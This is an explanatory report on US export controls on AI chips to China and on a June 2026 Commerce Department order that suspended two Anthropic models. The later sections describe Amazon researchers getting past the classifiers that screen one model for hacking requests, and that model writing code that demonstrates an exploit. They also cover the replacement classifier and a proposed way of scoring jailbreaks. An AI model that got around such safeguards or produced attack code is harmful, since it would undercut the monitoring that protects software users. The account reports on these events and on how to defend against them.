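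Data centres that already supply Chinese-owned companies with "significant" computing power have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose, though it apparently had the 12 million threshold in mind. BIS also gave itself a new power to send "is informed" letters about these uses.

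The rules exempt recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and posts. The data centre must provide computing to the Chinese-owned company only for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The exemption protects a large commercial business, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a rented chip is ranking videos or training a language model.

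To curb the smuggling of chips through third countries, BIS now separately requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign foundries make the chips they design. A foundry needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is approved by BIS or qualifies as authorised. Designers based in Israel, which has a large chip industry, cannot qualify as authorised, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those BIS has not already approved.

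### Attaching conditions to the chip

BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. The new rule avoids this problem by restricting how the chips are used. If the Japanese data centre later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" within Japan, even though the chips don't move. The operator then needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn buyers about this condition, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

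Export controls do not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in an American data centre, because the chip has not been exported.

It is also unclear whether BIS has the power to do this. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A data centre operator would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that its decision was poorly reasoned.

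BIS has also reinterpreted its 2023 rule, which requires a licence for chips "for" a company from an embargoed country. It now says the rule has always covered chips in a data centre where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Some of them may have relied on BIS's earlier advice, so punishing them would be hard to justify.

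BIS has little direct authority over a foreign operator with no business in the United States, but it can cut off the operator's supply of new chips. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that operators who miss the 90-day deadline risk future export restrictions, and that the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. These threats should work best on companies that plan to keep buying American chips. They are weaker against a company that set up a data centre only to serve one Chinese customer and can close it afterwards.

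## What export controls on AI chips have achieved

The American controls aim to limit the compute that Chinese companies can use for AI. They have made the best chips scarce in China, but Chinese companies still do much of their AI work on American-designed chips, which they smuggle in, rent abroad or buy in versions weak enough to be legal. The effect is hard to measure precisely because many of the people who hold these chips have good reason to hide them.

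### Where China's compute comes from

The fullest public estimate of China's AI compute comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. In October 2026 IFP put the total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It expected American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the 2027 total. IFP attributed 24% of China's current compute to remote rental and about 22% to smuggling, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. That leaves a little over half for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips.

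| Source of compute | Share in 2026 | Usual evidence | Largest unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 24% | Size of foreign data centres with Chinese tenants | Who the tenants are |
| Smuggled | 22% | Court cases, press investigations, counts of sellers | Smuggling that nobody has detected |
| Bought legally or made in China | About 54% | Sales figures and estimates of factory output | How many working chips Chinese factories make |

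Rental is hard to measure because cloud companies rarely name their customers, so analysts look for large data centres abroad whose tenants seem to be Chinese. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, finds that three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at such sites. ChinaTalk puts rental at about a fifth of China's compute, down from its April estimate of more than a third. The drop probably comes from its new estimation model, since the tracked sites grew quickly during 2026.

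Rented chips matter more for training than their share of China's compute suggests, because they sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute Chinese developers could use to train their most advanced models. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of ordinary American cloud companies' capacity could increase China's compute by over 60%.

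Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say left lawful supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. It lowers that figure to allow for false allegations and shipments that may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sells. The first method gives about 530,000 H100 equivalents and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

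The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, is that investigators and reporters find about 25% of it. Trade statistics provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

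The legal purchases included almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, which Epoch AI equates to about 220,000 H100s. In 2026 Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains that these cards, normally used for gaming and design, fall just under the controlled limits.

Estimates of China's total AI compute are at least as uncertain as the figures behind them. In April 2026 a ChinaTalk analyst added up shipments, smuggling, factory output and cloud access and got about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* then worked out how much compute China's AI companies would need for their workloads, and got 2.8 million. The second analyst admitted to a lot of guesswork, so the close match provides less support than it appears to. IFP's much higher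 figure came half a year later, so the difference reflects both growth and method.

### Licences for chips that mostly did not arrive

In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 Act to publish the government's licensing figures, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had approved 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips for Chinese companies in six months, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon alleges that the Chinese military backs all three.

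An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so full delivery would have increased IFP's total for China by nearly a fifth. Few chips seem to have arrived. The published entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off, which 80,000 Hours attributes to a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers.

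BIS was less willing to approve chips for Chinese data centres abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would provide about as much compute as Chinese companies already rent. BIS returned every application without acting on it, according to ChinaTalk.

### Megaspeed and Super Micro

Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. Nobody has shown in court where they went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China. Nvidia told Reuters that it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

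In March 2026 US prosecutors charged the co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, and two other people connected with the company. The indictment alleges a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology through a front company, which bought servers and passed most of them to brokers who sent them to China. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone. When an American official came to inspect the buyer's warehouse that December, the buyer allegedly showed dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. The case is continuing.

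These two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list, which also includes a college student with six chips. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted chips as part of larger equipment contracts. It traced only 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, sold this way in about half a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Inspectors would probably stop more compute from being diverted by checking a few very large buyers than by pursuing the many small dealers.

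Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Nvidia and the government now agree that smuggling happens, but they disagree about how much of it the company should have noticed.

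### Inspectors and the first effects of the rental rule

BIS has had few people abroad to find such schemes. In 2025 it had eight export control officers outside the United States, one of whom, in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia. Congress has since increased the funding. Mint reports that the number of officers should reach 20 by the end of 2026, with new posts in Malaysia and Thailand, and could reach 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress approves the president's budget request. Officers often arrange visits with data centres in advance. Operators tend to cooperate because refusing could get them blacklisted, but the advance notice gives dishonest operators time to set up dummies.

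Governments along the smuggling route can sometimes do more. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring permits to export AI chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries, so total smuggling probably fell by less.

The November 2026 rule on remote access had effects within days. The data centre company Damac, which provides infrastructure for Alibaba, abandoned a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that rents Nvidia chips to ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. People in the industry told The Wall Street Journal that some small operators with only Chinese customers might smuggle their chips into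 China instead.

ChinaTalk estimates that for every tenth of China's rented compute the rule stops, China's frontier compute will be delayed by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. The rule's effect depends heavily on its exemption for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. If BIS accepts that most of the chips this company uses at those sites only rank videos, the rule will achieve little there.

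### What Chinese developers do with less

Chinese developers have said they lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had narrower world knowledge than its leading rivals because it was trained with less compute. That month a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud told Reuters that China's leading models still depended on Nvidia for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reportedly postponed releases in November 2026 because it had lost access to chips.

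Chinese models are nevertheless close behind the best American ones. They have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November 2026, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly lowered Chinese models' standing.

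Developers can reduce computation by using only part of a model at a time. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them for each fragment of text. Developers also store numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and speeds up calculation but reduces precision. DeepSeek adopted an 8-bit format called FP8, and Chinese chip designers are now building their products around it, according to *China aims to triple AI chip output* (Tomás, 2025). DeepSeek is also rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips.

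Chinese developers can also save computing power by distilling stronger American models, which means sending them huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Beijing has rejected American accusations that Chinese companies use distillation maliciously.

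IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's training compute, which alone should put Chinese models 13 months behind. They are about 6.5 months behind, and IFP thinks distillation closes roughly half the gap. That would help Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips. Chip controls can't stop this copying, which offsets some of their effect. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* cautions that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories have also made innovations of their own. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the broader term "drafting" for all the benefits of following close behind, including published research and techniques that American laboratories have already tested.

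### What would have happened without the controls

Even without export controls, Chinese companies would have less compute than American ones because they have less money. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's major companies. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, names scarce capital as well as scarce compute as a constraint on Chinese AI.

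That is a spending ratio of about 7.5. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that America has roughly seven times China's total compute capacity. The controls themselves hold down Chinese spending, and Chinese companies might spend much more if they could buy the chips they want. The similarity of the two ratios therefore doesn't show that money explains the whole compute gap.

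The licence applications are better evidence of that unmet demand. Companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million H200-class chips to China in six months, equal to about three quarters of IFP's estimate of China's total compute. Buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need, but even if only a third of the demand was real, the old presumption of denial had kept a lot of compute out of China. Since the approvals, however, Beijing's own restrictions have also kept H200s out, and US controls can't be credited with that part.

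The Institute for Progress has estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China that year and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a smaller version of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, the ratio would fall below four to one.

The effect on Chinese factories is clearer, though it comes mostly from the controls on chipmaking machines and memory. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can't get EUV machines, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that this has kept it at the 7-nanometre generation. TSMC moved beyond that generation years ago.

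China wanted to make its own chips before any of these rules existed, and it set up its first national semiconductor fund in 2014. But the controls probably changed the behaviour of private companies, which had preferred Nvidia and now had a reason to buy from Huawei. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that chip scarcity also likely encouraged many of the efficiency gains in Chinese open models. Some of those gains would have come anyway, since American developers also want cheaper models.

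### Huawei, and Beijing's orders not to buy

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips Huawei makes this year will provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's. Huawei has had trouble with its yield, the share of chips that work when they leave the factory. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei had raised its yield to nearly 40%, double that of a year earlier.

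High-bandwidth memory is now the tighter limit on Huawei's AI chip output. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes, according to 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China produces for it that year, it would reach only about 11%. Huawei is improving its designs and has brought forward the release of its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027.

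The Chinese government has helped Huawei by discouraging purchases from Nvidia, its American competitor. In August 2025, shortly after the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to pause their orders during a security review. State-owned computing centres had to get more than half of their chips from Chinese manufacturers. In 2026 the government ordered technology companies to find alternatives to Nvidia's best products, but made some exceptions for the same three companies.

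China plans to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years and to buy at least 80% of the technology, such as chips, from local suppliers. Morgan Stanley expects this to raise China's self-sufficiency in AI chips from 42% in 2025 to 70% by the end of the decade, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*. That percentage can rise just because imports fall, so it is a poor measure of how much compute China has.

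China can retaliate against the controls by restricting rare earth exports. Its first restrictions, in April 2025, were mainly a response to American tariffs. Wider restrictions followed that October, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries. They required case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips and for AI with military uses. The two governments then suspended the October restrictions and the subsidiary rule. China's threat has therefore helped to stop one American export control, but it hasn't ended the restrictions on the best chips.

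### The dispute over whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls believe the next few years matter most. David Feith of the Hudson Institute argues that companies with more chips have an advantage in frontier AI because they can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. A lead of several months may also have practical value. If an American model can find flaws in widely used software six months before a Chinese one can, defenders have six months to repair them. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese laboratories have kept close through talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it would gain from stricter rules.

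Critics think the controls will delay China only briefly and do the United States permanent harm. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* predicts that China will reach advanced AI within a handful of years whatever Washington does, and recommends negotiating rules that apply to everyone instead. American Affairs describes a growing network of Chinese toolmakers around Huawei, driven partly by the need to replace American suppliers. Huang also sees a commercial loss, since Nvidia may never win back Chinese developers who move to Huawei's software. AI Central argues that Chinese planners have learned from Washington's repeated policy changes never to depend on American chips, even when they can buy them.

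The argument that export controls lose Nvidia sales is weaker while chips are scarce everywhere. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet demand in 2026 or 2027, so Nvidia can sell other buyers the chips it doesn't sell to China. The claim that selling chips to China would hold back Chinese chipmakers is also doubtful. The Institute for Progress thinks H200 exports would add to China's computing power and do little to slow its chip industry. Beijing's quotas support this view, because they reserve part of the market for Chinese chips however many Nvidia can offer.

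Another criticism is that the controls could hold back Chinese frontier models and still leave China ahead in robots and manufacturing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) points out that Chinese factories can use open models to collect valuable industrial data without the most advanced chips.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. People who expect AI to transform military and economic power by 2030 can accept a strong Huawei in 2035, while those who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, have more reason to worry about who supplies the world's chips ten years from now.

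Some evidence should come soon after the February 2027 licence deadline for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. If the controls work as supporters say, the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index should grow over the following year, especially for laboratories that relied on rented Nvidia chips. American companies are also tightening their defences against distillation, which could widen the gap too. Comparing Zhipu with a developer that switched early to Huawei chips would help separate the two causes.

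Huawei's total output of compute is the better test of the critics' case. Epoch AI forecasts that, with Chinese-made memory, this output will be about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. If it rises well above that, the controls will have delayed China less than supporters hoped. Sales outside China would be even stronger evidence, because buyers in Malaysia or Brazil are not subject to Beijing's quotas and would choose Huawei only if its chips were good enough, cheap enough or easier to get.

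## The US order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two AI models that people use over the internet. Until then, its export controls on AI had dealt almost entirely with chips. The department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the company's most capable models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later, after almost daily talks with the company, and no court has decided whether the order was lawful.

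### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like dangerous hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

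The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, then found a way around some of the safeguards, and their warning reached the White House. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) describes several calls in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told senior officials that the bypass was narrow.

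The two sides disagree about what officials asked for. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the request to pause came only that Friday, when the calls seem to have begun.

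Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, the kind BIS had used to restrict exports of Nvidia's chips in 2022. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. US citizens and permanent residents are not "foreign persons", but the order covered other foreigners inside the United States, including those Anthropic employed.

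Anthropic disabled both models that night and left its older ones running. It could do this within hours because the weights were on servers it controlled. Officials seem to have expected a complete shutdown. According to a journalist's post copied in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Lutnick answered "That's the point" when Amodei told him that the ban on foreign use meant "we can't have the model out".

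### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, and his department declined to comment. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

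Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed nothing special. On the night of the shutdown, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a small number of minor, known vulnerabilities. By 30 June the company had also acknowledged that, in one case, Fable wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But when Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the demonstration code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

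Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them at Nvidia and Adobe, also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The Commerce Department, which shut down the model, has its own testing centre, CAISI. Anthropic reports that researchers there judged both the original and the later safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

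Officials gave other reasons too. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, which might take a few weeks. Some press reports said a China-linked group had access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this claim came from a single source, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it.

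These reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic could repair a faulty safeguard, and it could check its customers more closely if a Chinese group had gained access. Taking the models away from everybody was necessary only if the aim was to gain time for repairs to government systems, and that aim had the least to do with exports.

Hoefer separates two tests a government could apply before acting against a model. The first is whether the model lets an attacker do something that other available tools do not, and Anthropic used this test to defend Fable. The second is whether the model has a dangerous ability, even a common one, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. The second test is easier for officials to apply, since they need not know what every rival model can do, but it would catch nearly every frontier model. The reason for it is also weaker for a model behind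 an API, which the provider can withdraw later, than for one whose weights are about to become public.

The government did not say what standard it was applying. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, and it was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted earlier in the year. This made it hard to rule out that officials had singled the company out, which outsiders could have checked against a published standard.

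### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5. The government restored the version with fewer safeguards first because only organisations that officials trusted could use it.

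A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments in the 30 June letter. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company published more specific promises the same day:

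- Government testers will get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and share its reports on attackers before it publishes them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

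Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the agreement a "fragile truce". Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for this and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The government had obtained early access to Anthropic's future models, although its executive order of 2 June had made such access voluntary, and it kept the threat that had produced the agreement.

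To partly make up for the lack of a standard, Anthropic is drafting a system for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would probably score low on the first measure. Officials could use the scores to support their arguments, but companies are writing the system, and someone would still have to decide what score is too high.

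### The two laws that Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the first letter. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which concerns emerging technologies. The other was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which concerns foreign military intelligence.

Section 4817, as published on FindLaw, requires federal agencies first to identify technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed each technology and how controls would affect American research, and they must let the public comment. The Commerce Secretary then controls these technologies, and can start with interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

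The Act therefore allows a letter to replace a published rule, but only for a technology that has been through the first step. Fable and Mythos had been on the market for three days. Commerce could argue that agencies had identified a broader category of AI, but it has not publicly named one. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House pressed Lutnick on this point on 18 June in a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the identification process, what evidence it had, and whether other public models had the same abilities.

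The second ground fits the order's speed better than its breadth. Under section 744.22(b), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services will get or use them. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names six countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers those under the strictest American embargoes. Its list of military intelligence agencies includes Russia's GRU.

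Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some reason to fear that foreign military intelligence would use them. A Russian agency could also gain access through a customer in another country. But it is strange to use a rule about a few countries' spies to require a licence for a Canadian hospital, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for doing so. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce normally sends such letters about particular buyers.

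Section 744.22 also requires BIS to review applications with a presumption of denial. If officials had followed it literally, they would have applied that presumption to the hospital as well as the GRU.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Even if both provisions applied to the models, Commerce could only require a licence for an export, a re-export or a transfer. Sending an item out of the United States is an export. So is a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, known as a deemed export. If an American engineer shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco, this counts as an export to Canada.

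Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or learns about them in speech or writing. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that under a 2016 BIS rule, potential access to technology alone is not a release.

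A user of Fable types a question and receives text. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might call the export: the weights, the answers or the access itself.

The law applies most clearly to the weights, because they are the technology itself. But Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees who work directly with them, not ordinary customers. Those employees may have included some whom Anthropic needed to repair the safeguard.

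An answer could count as technology if it contained information needed for a controlled product, such as software for cyberattacks. Commerce would then have a stronger case, because the user clearly receives the answer. But most answers contain no such information, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models by name without mentioning particular outputs. It also did not identify the controlled products that the models would help someone build or use.

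Commerce could still argue that access amounts to release, because a rival can distil a model from its answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that this laborious copying looks similar to working back from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to something like the source code. Skilled people can do that, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison helps only foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export.

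BIS's own earlier advice also counts against the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company asking about cloud services that a provider exports nothing by renting out computing power and does not have to ask about a customer's nationality. In 2026, Anthropic had to shut down two models because it had not collected its customers' nationalities.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended this reasoning twice. In 2011 it advised that foreign staff could maintain a cloud company's servers without receiving a deemed export of the customers' data, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What happens in the cloud stays in the cloud*. The closest case to Fable is in BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which covers foreign customers who use a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software but said there might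 be an export of technology, so Commerce has some room to argue that a dangerous answer from an AI model is an export of technology.

Congress had been working on this gap. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licences when foreign persons use controlled items through a network connection. The office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Lawler, presented it as closing a "loophole". The main worry was Chinese companies renting American chips, but the bill also covers other controlled items.

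The bill went to the Senate the next day and had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown thinks it suggests that legislators believed BIS lacked power over remote access. The bill does not prove this, since legislators sometimes restate a power to remove doubt. Still, the House vote, the three opinions and the text of the regulations all suggest that BIS lacked this power, and Commerce would probably have struggled in court on the question of access.

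### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The US government had already fought a long dispute over whether software can be an export. Until 1996 it treated strong encryption programs, which scramble messages so that only the recipient can read them, as munitions. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free one called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which people could lawfully take abroad and scan.

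Today's regulations still contain this oddity. They don't cover a printed book of encryption source code, but they generally cover the same code on a disk unless its author has made it public under certain conditions.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court in 1995, after the government required him to get a licence to publish an encryption method and its source code. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A panel of the appeals court agreed in 1999 and found that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication, partly because it gave officials too much discretion and no firm deadlines. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened the rules first, and the case ended in 2003 without a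 final ruling on them.

Lutnick's order had the features that troubled the panel: broad discretion, no criteria and no end date. But Bernstein wanted to publish ideas that other programmers could read, while Anthropic was selling access to a model whose code it kept secret, so its free speech claim is less direct. The users' claim may be stronger, since they wanted to receive text.

They might also have relied on the protection that economic sanctions law gives to "informational materials", such as books and films. The Harvard Law Review essay treats export regulations as lacking this limit. However, Section 4817 forbids the Commerce Secretary from using that section to control technology covered by the same protection. If Fable's answers are informational materials, one of Lutnick's two legal grounds would not cover them.

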